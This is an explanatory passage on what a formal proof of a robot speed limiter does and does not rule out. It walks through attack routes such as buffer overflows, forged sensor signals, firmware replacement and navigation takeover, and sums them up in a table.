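1. An attacker who can run any code inside a component can make it do anything the machine allows.
2. The specification forbids at least one thing the machine allows.
3. The proof shows that the component never does the forbidden thing, whatever input it receives.

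No input can therefore give an attacker free control of the component, since the attacker could use that control to do the forbidden thing. Suppose a malformed speed request could overflow a buffer in the limiter and let an attacker run code there. The attacker could then output 2.0 m/s while the "person near" signal was true and v_max was 0.5. The proof rules out that output, so no such overflow exists. The engineers did not have to list the ways of injecting code, and the proof also covers ways that nobody has invented yet.

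The argument is valid, and it gives engineers a good reason to verify small, exposed components. But each premise restricts where it applies.

The guarantee "whatever input it receives" covers only what the proof models. If the engineers verified the limiter as a mathematical function, the model has no buffers, so the proof can't show that the machine code is free of buffer overflows. To show that, the proof has to cover the code that runs, and the compiler, runtime and processor have to work correctly. In the lean-zip test, the memory bug was in the runtime, beneath the verified code. Installing new firmware also falls outside the proof, because it gives an attacker free control without sending the old program any input.

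The first premise requires full control of a component that could break the condition. If an attacker takes over the navigation software, the limiter's condition still holds, because the limiter was designed to withstand bad requests. But the attacker can drive the robot anywhere below the speed limit, park it across a fire exit or copy images from its cameras. SECOMP and the Unmanned Little Bird deliberately allow for an attacker controlling one component while the property of the whole system still holds. A proved condition therefore rules out takeovers only of components that could break it. A flaw that gives less than full control may also remain, such as one that leaks memory through timing but cannot change the speed.

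The argument extends to sensors and stored settings only if the specification describes the outcome. In that case, an attacker who falsified a sensor that matters could break the specification, so the proof must rule this out. The limiter's condition does not describe the outcome, so it stays true when an attacker forges the signal or raises v_max. Either attack would break a condition about real people and a fixed limit of 0.5 m/s. But to prove that condition, the engineers would have to show that nobody can falsify the signal. If they simply assume this, the theorem still holds when an attacker forges the signal, because the forgery violates one of its assumptions.

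| How the attacker reaches the robot | Does the limiter's proof exclude it? |
|---|---|
| Malformed speed request that takes over the limiter | Yes, if the proof covers the machine code and the hardware works as modeled |
| False "person near" signal | No, the condition trusts the signal |
| Higher v_max | No, the condition allows any value |
| Takeover of the navigation software | No, the limiter's condition still holds |
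| New firmware | No, the proof is about the old program |
| Maintenance connection | No, the command never reaches the limiter |

Only one of these six routes requires the attacker to take over the limiter's verified code through its inputs. KRACK, the forged motor commands on RAVEN II and the humanoid's glass of water also did not depend on taking over a verified component. The argument matters more for a program that reads complicated data from strangers, such as a network message parser, because takeover through an input is a much larger share of the danger there.
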